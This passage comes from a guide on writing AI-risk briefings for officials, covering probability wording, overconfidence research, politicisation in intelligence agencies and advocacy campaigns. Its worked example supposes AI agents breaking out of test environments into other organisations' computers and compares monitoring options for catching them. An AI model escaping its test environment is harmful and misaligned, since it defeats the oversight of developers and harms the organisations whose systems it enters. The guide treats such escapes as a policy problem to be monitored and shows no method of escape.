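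The result should be applied to AI with care. In the rescue scenario, caution meant not acting, but an official who reads that an AI accident has a 10% chance could be cautious either by making a rule to prevent it or by waiting for stronger evidence. The Air University officials who saw numbers were more willing to wait, but an official with an implementation date may not be able to. A briefing that gives a number should therefore also give the decision deadline and the consequences of waiting.

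The wording also affects how far people trust the writer afterwards. Collins and Mandel ran two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, in which a financial adviser forecast whether a share price would rise a lot. People found an adviser who had called the rise "unlikely" less credible than one who had given a low percentage if the rise happened, and more credible if it didn't. When the adviser thought a rise was likely, using words or a percentage made no difference to his credibility.

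The explanation seems to be that people heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy, then judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out well and hardly at all by how accurate the forecast was. Many AI risks are low-probability events, so this case matters most. A researcher who calls an accident "unlikely" may seem to be advising officials to do nothing about it, and she will lose credibility if it happens. "A 10% chance" sounds less like advice. If she wants to recommend something, Collins and Mandel suggest arguing for it openly and keeping the forecast numerical.

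### How well people estimate probabilities

The evidence that numbers help readers is clearer than the evidence that they help writers. In another experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials 35 questions, such as what the chances were that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. The team graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

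The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse, mostly because they gave more extreme answers. But the gap shrank to 6% under an alternative way of converting phrases into numbers. It also came largely from the worst performers. Among officials who scored better than the median, those who used percentages did not do significantly worse.

A much larger study found that officials' overconfidence matters more than whether they use numbers or words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials attending courses at four military colleges. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Among officials who used words, statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

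Such overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. If 57% of a set of statements are true, someone who gives each one a 90% chance of being true gets an average score of 0.35, and someone who gives each one 57% gets 0.245. Lower scores are better, and a person who knows nothing and answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25.

Friedman then had a random group read a note before the survey. The note, which took about two minutes to read, explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better by being less certain. This group averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. But it still did worse than it would have by answering 50% to every question. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect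 lasted.

He also found that people tend to overestimate the chance that a statement they are shown is true. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but over 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

These were quick answers, mostly about matters of fact, and a researcher who has spent months on a question should do better. Professional analysts can even be underconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident overall. But AI researchers, like these officials, seldom learn whether their probability judgments were accurate. A researcher can get some practice by writing down probabilities for twenty or thirty questions that will be settled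 in the next few months, such as whether a regulator will publish a draft on time, and then calculating her Brier score.

### Are numbers for AI risks false precision?

The objection to numbers is strongest for events that have never happened. A weather forecaster who says 30% can look back on thousands of similar days. Nobody has a record of AI systems permanently escaping their developers' control, so a researcher who puts the chance at 10% by 2035 has not measured anything. Officials may still treat the figure as a measurement, particularly if they see it without its explanation. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts raised this worry in the 1970s, and US agencies used it in a 2007 estimate on Iraq to explain why they gave no numbers.

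One reply is that an official has to estimate how likely the harm is to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. If the researcher doesn't give a number, the official will guess one, as the State Department's planner did with "serious possibility". The vague phrase hides the disagreement without reducing it.

Another reply is that a number need not be precise. "Between 5% and 30%" is no more precise than "likely" in ICD 203, since each covers a range of 25 points. Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost €10 million and halve the chance of an accident that would cost €1 billion. The safeguard is worth paying for if the chance of an accident is above 2%, because halving it would then save more than €10 million on average. If the researcher's range is 5–30%, all of it is above 2% and the official doesn't need a better estimate. If the range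 is 0.5–10%, the official knows that more research could change the decision, because the true chance could be above or below 2%.

The evidence also gives some support to using numbers, since Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers made officials overconfident about acting and found no sign that they did. But their scenarios were about military missions, where officials have some idea of what 80% means in practice. None of these experiments was about AI or an event without precedent, so it is an assumption that officials would treat a figure for losing control of AI as carefully as a figure for a rescue mission.

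Experience can reduce the discomfort, at least among writers. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes had his Canadian unit put a number beside each expression of likelihood, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts resisted because they feared percentages would look like scientific measurements, which is partly why Barnes used tenths. The analysts got used to the numbers, and Barnes thought the practice made them pay more attention to their judgments.

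The critics are right when a researcher's honest range for an event is something like 1–90%. The numbers then add nothing, and Kent's bare "possible" is the better word, along with an explanation of why nobody can say more. She can then look for a related event whose likelihood she can estimate. For example, she may be unable to estimate the chance that AI will permanently escape human control, but able to estimate the chance that developers will report another break-out from a test environment this year. She should say that this estimate is no substitute for the first, but it gives the official something to plan around.

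A range is the wrong way to report a split between experts, because readers would take "10–70%" as a single vague opinion. The basis for any number should be in the same sentence or the next, not in a footnote.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a researcher is writing for staff at the EU's AI Office, who have to decide which records to demand from developers about their test environments. She writes in her draft, "There is a serious possibility that AI agents will escape from testing again in the near future."

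She first defines the event, because "escape" could cover anything from one stray request to the internet to an attack on another company. She writes: "There is a serious possibility that an AI model under test will get into another organisation's computers without permission, and that its developer or a public authority will confirm this, in the near future." This wording lets anyone check whether the event has happened. Some cases will go unnoticed or undisclosed, so a confirmed case is less likely than a case occurring at all, and she has to tell the reader that.

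Next she replaces "in the near future" with dates that matter to the reader. She chooses 1 January to 1 August 2027 because the AI Act's deadline for older general-purpose models is 2 August, and the staff will probably want their demands settled by then. The period is 213 days, or 0.58 of a year.

To estimate the likelihood, she looks for past cases. Suppose two in 2026 fit her definition, one involving OpenAI's agents and one involving Anthropic's. If such cases happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a fraction *t* of a year is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With *r* = 2 and *t* = 0.58, that is 69%. Two cases are very little evidence, so she also tries a rate of one a year, which gives 44%, and three a year, which gives 83%. The rate may not be steady either. Developers have probably tightened their test environments since the summer, but they are also testing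 more agents.

People tend to overrate whatever possibility they are considering, so she asks a colleague who hasn't seen her calculation how likely it is that *no* such case will come to light in those seven months. He says 45%. That and her 69% add up to 114%, so she scales both down to total 100%, which lowers her estimate to about 60%. The correction is rough, but it is in the direction that Friedman's data suggest. She also lowers both ends of her range a little, to 40% and 80%.

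The briefing now reads: "We estimate a 60% chance (range 40–80%) that, between 1 January and 1 August 2027, an AI model under test will get into another organisation's computers without permission and that its developer or a public authority will confirm this. The estimate starts from two such cases in 2026. The chance that a model will get in, whether or not anyone confirms it, is higher."

She leaves out "likely" because a range of 40–80% spans three of the likelihood terms in ICD 203. If an editor insists on a word, she can write "likely (60%)" and keep the range. She can then state her confidence in a separate sentence.

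The new version is more than three times as long as the old one and easier to dispute. A developer's lawyer could question the count of two cases, and a statistician could question the assumption of a steady rate. This helps the AI Office because its staff can see which objection would change the figure and by how much. Nobody could have shown that "a serious possibility" was wrong, but on 2 August 2027 the researcher will know whether the event happened. If it didn't, that won't prove that 60% was a bad estimate. But if she keeps a list of such forecasts, after a few dozen she can show the next official how often the events she put at 60% happened.

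## Keeping analysis apart from advocacy

The researcher who put a 60% chance on another break-out by August 2027 probably also has a view about what the AI Office should do. She may think, for example, that it should make developers record everything an agent does during a test. If she puts that recommendation in the same paragraph as her estimate, the staff can't tell whether the estimate led her to the recommendation or the recommendation influenced the estimate, and she may not be sure herself.

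In ICD 203, ODNI forbids analysts to let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments. The rule covers sincere preferences as well as pressure from above, so an honest analyst under no pressure can still break it. Analysts can still write about policy, since ODNI also tells them to address the implications of their work for the reader, including factors that affect "opportunities for action". An analyst in the researcher's position could explain what each kind of record would show the AI Office and what it would cost, but could not recommend one.

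### Kent, Kendall and the right distance

Analysts have argued since the 1940s about how closely they can work with policymakers without taking on their preferences. Sherman Kent argued for distance in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, trace his view to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that governments should separate the staff who investigate from the staff who act. Kent feared "captured intelligence", meaning research that serves a policy already chosen. His ideal analyst stood behind the policymaker with "the book opened at the right page", ready to point out a fact the policymaker might neglect.

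Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had worked in intelligence, reviewed Kent's book in the journal *World Politics* the same year. He complained that Kent treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, for analysts to read out to the planners. Kendall wanted analysts to help politicians see which parts of a situation the United States could change. That requires knowing what the politicians want to achieve, so analysts have to work closely with them.

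The two men were closer than this sounds. In 1948 Kent had written to the director of the CIA to warn that the agency's analysts would suffer from a lack of "close, confidential, and friendly guidance". He wanted one of them to attend staff discussions at the National Security Council. He worried both about analysts who bent to policy and about analysts who did not know what policymakers needed.

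Later writers have mostly moved towards Kendall's view. Jack Davis, the CIA veteran who interviewed Blackwill, wrote a history of the debate and encouraged analysts to identify opportunities for action and work out what would follow from each, but leave the choice to policymakers. In 2010, Kerbel and Olcott wanted analysts to talk problems through with policymakers as a regular service. They point out that the fear of getting too close to policymakers seems to have come entirely from analysts, and that official inquiries between 1966 and 1996 repeatedly found that the agencies did not know what their readers needed.

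They also retell a story from Thomas Fingar, who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau and later ran analysis for ODNI. After he briefed Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, she asked him what she should do. He said he was an analyst and didn't do policy. She replied that she didn't do analysis, and asked again. She explained that she might not follow his advice, but she respected his judgment and wanted to hear it. Fingar then suggested a course of action.

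This is a single anecdote, and the conditions were favourable. Albright knew Fingar, had heard the information before she asked for his opinion, and could tell the two apart. A written briefing gets forwarded to people who have never met its writer, so the document itself has to show which parts are information and which are opinion.

The debate also applies differently to an outside researcher, who seldom gets close enough to an official to absorb the official's preferences. Her own convictions, colleagues and funders are more likely to influence her. So she can follow Kendall when she chooses her question, by finding out what the official is trying to do and what can still change, and follow Kent when she answers it.

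### What happens when experts want to persuade

Much of the literature on slanted analysis consists of recollections, but *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments on how experts write when they have a reason to persuade.

The first, in April 2024, used 1,000 adults in the United States. Half of them were "senders", who saw what share of the balls in a box were red and told a partner the chance of drawing a red one. Some senders wrote each message twice, once with a number ("66 percent") and once with a term from a menu of 13, such as "improbable", and then chose which version they preferred to send. Depending on the round, a sender was more likely to win a bonus if the partner guessed accurately, guessed high, or guessed low. Senders chose words 14% of the time when the bonus rewarded accuracy, and about 25 percentage points more often when it rewarded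 persuasion.

In the second experiment, 145 academic social scientists described how large an effect researchers had found for a real policy programme, and 66 policymakers then guessed the size of the effect. The academics chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time when they had a reward for accuracy, and 41% of the time when they had a reward for making the effect look large.

Thaler and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of lying. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who writes "66 percent" has lied, but one who writes "probable" can defend the word even though the partner may take it to mean 66%. The messages fit this explanation. Among senders who gained from a high guess, 26% of numerical messages overstated the chance by more than three points, compared with 49% of worded ones.

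Senders who stood to gain misled their readers. In the first experiment, partners guessed 22.7 points higher when the sender gained from a high guess than when the sender gained from a low one. Half of the partners knew exactly what their sender stood to gain, and even they didn't correct for it enough. In the second experiment, policymakers' guesses were 22% larger when the academic had a reason to persuade.

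The result for policymakers is the least certain, because there were only 66 of them and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042). The academics also knew the true figure and were trying to win a bonus, whereas a researcher estimating an AI risk usually doesn't know the true figure and may be trying to prevent a disaster. Nobody has tested whether conviction has the same effect as a bonus. Conviction could make a vague word more tempting, because the researcher believes the alarming reading is right.

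Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence available, because real academics were writing to real policymakers. Policymakers Lab's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, a summary from the University of Warwick group that recruited the policymakers, advises encouraging experts to put numbers beside their words. A researcher can also apply the finding to her own draft by searching for words such as "substantial" and "serious" and asking why each one has no number. She is using the word to persuade if an honest number would impress the reader less.

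Ranges need the same check. Another group of senders in the first experiment could give either an exact number or a range ten points wide. They chose the range 22% of the time when rewarded for accuracy and more than half the time when rewarded for persuasion. A range can be skewed in the writer's favour and still contain the true value. The researcher's "60% (range 40–80%)" is safer than "40–80%" because she commits to a best estimate that others can check.

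### How intelligence agencies handle complaints

Intelligence officers call it "politicisation" when someone bends analysis to suit a policy, whether or not party politics is involved. Barry Zulauf, ODNI's analytic ombuds from 2018 to 2021, lists three forms in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021). Political appointees may try to change analysts' conclusions, managers may direct analysts towards a conclusion that readers would like, and analysts may alter their own work to support or oppose a policy.

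An analyst who sees this happen can complain to a person or office that ODNI requires every agency to name for such concerns, and must normally go there first. At the CIA, a statute provides for a separate ombudsman (Counsel Stack, *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*). If the agency's procedure fails, or the analyst thinks it won't keep her complaint confidential, she can go to ODNI's ombuds, who can advise her, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry. The ombuds may hold no other job at ODNI. Complaints to the ombuds stay confidential unless they reveal serious misconduct or breaches of law or ethics.

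The system was tested in 2020, when analysts complained about how officials were presenting intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in that year's US election. The analysts had asked their managers for help, but almost all of them told Zulauf that this had not resolved their concerns. Ombuds from three agencies then brought the matter to him. He compared officials' public statements with the written analysis, interviewed analysts and leaders, and concluded that officials had misrepresented assessments and that the misrepresentation could be traced to the top of ODNI. He also told the Senate Intelligence Committee in a letter that some China analysts had been reluctant to see their findings put forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies.

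Zulauf and his deputy told the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, that he and other leaders had violated the law. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Instead, Ratcliffe made sure the report went out unchanged. Zulauf is describing his own conduct, but he credits Ratcliffe with the outcome. By his account, the process depended on individual analysts who would risk their careers, an ombuds who was ready to lose his job, and a director who let the criticism through.

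### The dispute over the 2016 election assessment

Ratcliffe became director of the CIA in 2025, and that May he ordered a review of a December 2016 assessment of Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. In it, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the last judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

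The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes serious faults in how analysts produced that assessment. The main writers had less than a week to draft it and less than two days to agree the text with other agencies. Agency heads left out the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented over Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002. Before the analysts held their only meeting to agree the text, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told his workforce that agency heads had reached a "strong consensus". The judgment that Putin wanted to help Trump did not merit high confidence, because it depended heavily on one report, and the assessment omitted credible reports that he was less committed to either candidate.

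The FBI's leaders had also insisted on including the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump. Senior CIA managers objected. The agency heads compromised by putting a summary in an annex, with a note that the writers had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions. But the main text listed the annex as one of four items supporting the judgment about Trump.

Supporters of the administration see this as proof that President Obama's officials politicised intelligence. When Ratcliffe released the review, he wrote that these officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". In a 2025 fact sheet, ODNI complained more broadly that partisan officials had used the office's long-range forecasting group to push a political agenda in breach of tradecraft standards. The review contains some good evidence for this view, because a director announced a consensus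 early, overrode his specialists on the dossier, and published a paper without the contrary reports.

Critics reply that the reviewers called the assessment as a whole "defensible" and most of its tradecraft robust. The 2016 writers consistently said that nobody had pressed them towards particular conclusions. The reviewers also checked the raw intelligence behind the central report and thought the writers had read it correctly. The Japan Times noted that Ratcliffe had not mentioned the support for the earlier conclusion when he released the review. An Associated Press article, reproduced in the Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report* (2025), adds that the review does not address the evidence behind the original conclusions, including the findings of a bipartisan Senate committee.

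On the review's own evidence, the paper was largely sound but overstated one judgment. The reviewers asked whether the hurry had a political motive but did not establish one, so both sides can claim that ICD 203 supports them. The standards help people describe what went wrong with a paper, but are much less help in establishing why. People applying them may not even agree on the description. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that ICD 203 assumes reviewers can apply its standards consistently and that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning.

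The dispute also exposed gaps in how the CIA reviews its work. The agency routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but officers who were there told the reviewers that in 2017 they had thought a review of this paper was too politically sensitive. The agency therefore did the review eight years late, under a director appointed by the president the paper was about. By then, even careful criticism looked partisan. Brennan later came under criminal investigation. He sued the Justice Department in 2026, and his lawyers said the government had "vindictively singled out" their client, according to CBS News' *Former CIA Director John Brennan sues Justice Dept., Trump officials* (2026).

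The other gap is that the ombuds works for the people most able to apply pressure. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), who are harsh critics of the administration, make this objection in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*. They describe what happened in 2025 after the National Intelligence Council assessed that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua had not entered the US at the direction of Venezuela's president. That undercut the government's case in court, and ODNI's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. He refused, and the director, Tulsi Gabbard, removed him.

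An ombuds can investigate a distorted paper, but no one files a complaint about a paper that analysts were afraid to write. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write on topics they think might be controversial, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. His party was preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the agencies, so he had a partisan interest in the claim.

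Most AI researchers have no ombuds, so they have to catch slanted analysis before they send it. The 2016 paper shows that a disclaimer on an annex does little good if the main text uses the annex as evidence. It also shows that a weak judgment can discredit strong ones. For that reason, two senior CIA managers had wanted to cut the sentence about helping Trump, telling Brennan it was unnecessary and would invite "very politicized inquiry".

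### Briefings that openly advocate

Campaigners such as ControlAI do not claim to be neutral. ControlAI asks UK parliamentarians to sign a public statement that recognises the risk of extinction from AI, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez reported in 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she had met agreed to back the campaign. lgonza and a co-writer (2026) reported that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on Parliament.

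lgonza gives a newer success rate of about 48.5%. It is tempting to conclude that ControlAI had become more persuasive, but the two figures count different things. The newer one leaves out lawmakers who already supported the cause before a meeting and those who signed without one.

Both writers belong to a group that was founded by some of ControlAI's staff and collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this, say that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft, and invite criticism. They compare ControlAI's campaign with eight others, conclude that it is among the fastest they found, and recommend giving it more money.

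ControlAI's record compares less well with that of the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership and signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's Westminster signatories are split almost equally between MPs and peers, so it had about 46 MPs after sixteen months. Its record is still impressive, because hardly any legislator had spoken publicly about extinction from AI when it began, whereas the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a well-known cause.

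A signature shows that a lawmaker will support a statement in public, but not that they understand the evidence or would vote for a particular law. The campaign has gone somewhat beyond signatures. In March 2026 a cross-party group of 11 MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

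García Martínez writes that when an advocate simply asserts that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker is likely to ask "How so?" So she starts her briefings with a 2023 statement on extinction risk and shows the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. She also sets out her main argument in steps that an opponent can attack: AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, those industries must meet strict safety standards, and therefore AI should too.

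ControlAI's briefing is honest advocacy, since the lawmaker knows who is speaking, what she wants and why, but it would be incomplete as analysis. A list of worried experts doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree, and the comparison with bridges and medicines depends on engineers being able to test AI in a similar way. ControlAI shouldn't be expected to argue the other side as fully as its own, so a lawmaker who has heard only from ControlAI and the companies still needs a briefing from somebody who isn't asking for a signature.

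### Should a researcher who fears catastrophe stay neutral?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles an expert can take, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. The "pure scientist" gives the visitor some facts about nutrition. The "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. The "issue advocate" argues for one restaurant. The "honest broker" explains what all the restaurants offer and lets the visitor choose. Pielke accepts all four roles but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert claims to be reporting only the science while steering people towards one choice.

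He also argues that the right role depends on the problem. If a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so accurate information more or less settles what to do. Information can't settle a dispute about abortion, because people disagree about values. As with a tornado, nobody wants an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely it is, which measures would prevent it, and how much growth or freedom to give up for a small reduction in risk. An expert who treats the two problems as the same will present her own answers to those questions as though they were facts.

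One argument for neutrality is that a researcher knows how models behave in tests but has no special knowledge of how to weigh safety against jobs or medical progress, and voters did not choose her to do it. Her fear is also weaker evidence than it feels. People who think AI is safe rarely make a career of studying its dangers, so her colleagues' agreement partly reflects who joined the field. Finally, an official who catches one researcher exaggerating will probably trust the next one less.

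On the other side, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should tell the council to close the bridge, not just report the crack's length. A researcher who believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and that a certain rule would halve that chance, thinks the rule would remove five percentage points of risk. Some damage to her reputation matters little by comparison. If she stayed out of the argument, it would still be unbalanced, because companies have far more access to ministers than anyone else does. She may also be one of the few people who know enough to say which rule would work.

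Researchers who advocate for a policy may lose less credibility than neutral researchers fear. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans social media posts by an invented climate scientist. He lost credibility when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, but not when he called for action in general or for limits on emissions from power plants. The participants were members of the public reading a single post about climate, and an official who has to defend a decision against a company's lawyers may be less forgiving.

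The bridge example is the best argument for speaking out, and it works because engineers broadly agree on what a crack of that size means. Experts agree almost as broadly on some AI findings. If a researcher finds that a developer's test environment has an open connection to the internet, she should recommend closing it. But whether governments should ban the development of superintelligence depends on disputed forecasts and on values, so her recommendation on that question deserves less weight, and she should state its assumptions.

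None of the arguments for speaking out justifies slanting the analysis. Even the risk of extinction doesn't justify a little exaggeration, because sincere people whose fears are mistaken could reason the same way, and an official can't tell them apart from those who are right. A researcher who is right about the danger may also be wrong about the remedy, so exaggeration can lead a government to adopt the wrong measure. The researcher will also need the official's trust again, since California reviews its definition every year and the EU keeps revising its guidance.

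A researcher who fears catastrophe doesn't have to stay neutral, but she does have to say when she is advocating. How much advocacy makes sense depends on her position. Someone who tests models for a government, or writes for the *International AI Safety Report*, should make few recommendations, since her work is useful largely because people on every side will read it. An independent researcher has more freedom. Either can give an official a numerical estimate of the danger, because that estimate is a judgment like any other and does not by itself favour a particular rule.

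### Ways to separate the two, and what they cost

The most reliable method is to write two documents. The researcher sends the AI Office her analysis of break-outs and makes her case for full records in a separate paper with its own title. Yoshua Bengio makes a similar separation. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the international report he chairs makes no specific recommendations. Writing two documents takes more work, often just before a deadline, and an official who reads only the analysis may miss the measure that the researcher thinks matters most. If the analysis cites the recommendation as support, it will also repeat the mistake with the dossier.

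If a consultation accepts only one submission, the researcher can put the recommendation at the end under its own heading and state the preference behind it: "I recommend full records because I would accept higher costs for developers to understand more break-outs. Someone who gave more weight to those costs might prefer connection logs." To test the separation, she can delete that section and reread the rest. If the analysis seems incomplete without it, she wrote the analysis to lead up to the recommendation. A separate heading adds only a few lines, but it protects the analysis less than a separate document would, because a journalist or lobbyist can still quote the recommendation as a finding.

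She can also set out several options with their likely consequences, as Pielke's honest broker would. For the AI Office, her table might look like this:

| Option | What it would probably show | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on developers' incident reports | Break-outs that developers notice and choose to report | Misses the ones they overlook or play down |
| Require logs of network connections during tests | Most attempts to reach outside systems | Shows that an agent got out, but little about how it planned to |
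| Require a record of everything the agent does | The steps that led to an attempt, as well as the attempt | Huge files, trade secrets, and few staff to read them |

The researcher prefers the last option, but the table still gives the reasons against it. Presenting options takes more work than making a recommendation, because she has to study measures she doesn't favour. A writer can also disguise a recommendation by surrounding her favourite option with two absurd ones. One protection is to ask someone who prefers each option to check its row. An official who is short of time may find three options less useful than one clear answer and may ask, as Albright did, what the researcher would do. She should have an answer ready and say that it is her opinion.

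Disclosure can take two sentences: "My institute receives about half its income from a foundation that funds work on catastrophic AI risk. I think AI has about a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2050, and I favoured stricter testing rules before I began this study." Most researchers disclose their funding, but few disclose their views, which may shape the work more. Some readers will stop reading at the disclosure, and an opponent may quote the 10% to dismiss everything else. Disclosure also can't make up for a slanted text, since the partners in Thaler and colleagues' experiment corrected too little for slant even when they knew what the sender stood to gain.

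The last practice is to have someone who disagrees review the draft before it goes out. For the paper on records, that could be an engineer at an AI company who thinks the AI Office already asks for too much. Even a rushed review can help. In 2016 the NSA and a few others objected to "high confidence" at their only meeting, so the writers separated the judgment about Trump from the stronger ones. The NSA then gave that judgment moderate confidence, which the CIA's reviewers later thought was closer to the standards.

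Review of this kind uses up several of the days left before the cut-off date. It may also mean showing unpublished results to someone with an interest in the outcome, and a hostile reviewer can cause delay by raising one objection after another. The researcher can limit the delay by setting a date for comments and asking the reviewer only which sentences he thinks the evidence does not support. If they still disagree on that date, she can print his objection in his own words next to the claim he disputes.

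## Writing and delivering the briefing

By March 2027 the researcher who studied recruitment software may have eighty pages of results, and the Commission staff drafting the template for monitoring plans may have only ten minutes to read them. Intelligence services face this problem every day and use different formats for different readers and questions.

### Formats in intelligence work

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that US agencies prepare for the president and a few senior officials, mostly about new developments. A briefer often presents it in person, answers the questions she can and takes the rest back to the analysts. An outside researcher can write articles of the same length but cannot have the same daily contact with officials.

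A National Intelligence Estimate covers a larger question, often over several years, and opens with a few pages of "key judgments". The format suits questions that will stay open for a long time, because officials can return to the document. But many readers stop after the key judgments, and some, like Blackwill, don't read the estimate at all, so doubts that appear only in the body will not reach them.

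In a spoken briefing, the speaker can see what the listener doesn't follow and explain it again. Leaving a short document afterward gives the listener something accurate to pass on.

Most AI researchers write for someone like the mid-level official described in *Intelligence and You* (Katz, 2018). At nine in the evening, he has to write a paper for a National Security Council meeting the next morning. Unopened intelligence books overflow his safe, and he has cancelled more morning briefings than he has held. He can barely remember the analysts' names, and they have gone home. Katz, who worked in both intelligence and policy, says this is not uncommon. A briefing for this official has to make sense without its writer there to explain it, and it should contain sentences he can copy into his own paper without changing their meaning.

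### One message first

In ICD 203, ODNI requires a paper to "present a clear main analytic message up front". A paper with several judgments still needs one message that follows from all of them together. Suppose the recruitment researcher found that the software's error rate rose from 4% at sale to 6% after six months, that tests before sale gave no warning of this, and that monthly checks would have caught most of the rise by the third month. Her message could be the point that matters most for the template: "Companies that test recruitment software only before selling it will probably miss a rise in errors that monthly checks would catch."

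Analysts must also explain, without using stock phrases, whether a judgment is new, unchanged or different from what they published before. For example, the researcher who forecast another break-out could write in May: "In January we put the chance at 60%. We now put it at 40%, because four months have passed without a confirmed case."

ODNI wants visuals where they would convey something better than text, particularly relationships in space or time. The recruitment researcher could plot the error rate by month as a line, shade the spread between products, and mark when monthly and six-monthly checks would fall. Charts have to meet the same standards as the prose, so hers needs a source and has to show the uncertainty. Leaving out the shading to make the chart cleaner would remove a caveat.

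### One page and an annex

The layout below comes to about 440 words. The lengths are a judgment and don't come from a trial.

| Part | What goes in it | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The main message, as a sentence | 15 |
| Line under the title | The decision, its date, the writer, and the date of this version | 25 |
| Main message | The judgment, its likelihood, and what it means for the decision | 60 |
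| Evidence | Two or three findings, each with the conditions of the test | 120 |
| Doubts | Reasons for the level of confidence, the most important assumption, the best contrary evidence | 80 |
| Options | What each choice still open would probably do, side by side | 80 |
| Changes | What has changed since the last version, and what would change the judgment | 30 |
| Contact and interests | Phone number, email address, who paid for the work | 30 |

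The Rural Health Research Gateway's *Policy Brief*, a guide for health researchers, allows longer briefs, with a limit of four to six pages or 3,000 words. That length may suit an official who has set aside time to read, which Katz's official has not done.

The annex is for readers who want to test the claims, such as a specialist colleague or a company's lawyer. It contains the method, all the results, definitions, alternative explanations and any reviewer's objections. Its paragraphs are numbered so the front page can refer to them. Any fact that could reverse the main message has to appear on the front page as well.

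If the briefing runs past one page, the researcher should cut general background on AI first, then the history of the study, then the third finding. If it is still too long, the researcher should cut another whole finding along with its conditions, never the conditions alone, because "errors rose by half" is a much broader claim than "errors rose by half in the twelve products we tested". The likelihood, its range and the main assumption should always stay.

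### A public model

The European Parliament's research service publishes short, public "At a glance" notes for members. Its *AI Act* (2025) explains the Act's timetable. It names its author, Tristan Marcelin, gives the date of the last update (21 October 2026) and estimates the reading time at five minutes. It opens with a two-sentence summary. One diagram shows how the Act is organised and another shows seven dates on a timeline, each with its data source underneath. Links in the text lead to the regulation and other official documents.

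The links let readers catch errors in the text. Marcelin writes that the Council and the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on 29 May 2026, but a reader who follows the link can see that the regulation is dated 8 July.

A researcher can copy nearly all of this, especially the visible update date. But the note is almost entirely settled facts about a law, so she has to add a place for likelihood, confidence and contrary evidence.

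The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet from May 2026, is closer to what AI researchers usually produce. It gives a fair account of three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but normal technology. This makes it a reasonable introduction for an official new to the subject. It is less useful to an official who has to make a decision, because it opens with general background and its two pages of recommendations are not tied to any pending decision.

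### What trials with officials have found

The best evidence that briefing officials can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Mayors who came received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% did. Attending the talk raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points.

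Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the average effect across all those invited was probably closer to four points. The letters were also cheap and easy to send, whereas AI rules are seldom cheap and easy to implement. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

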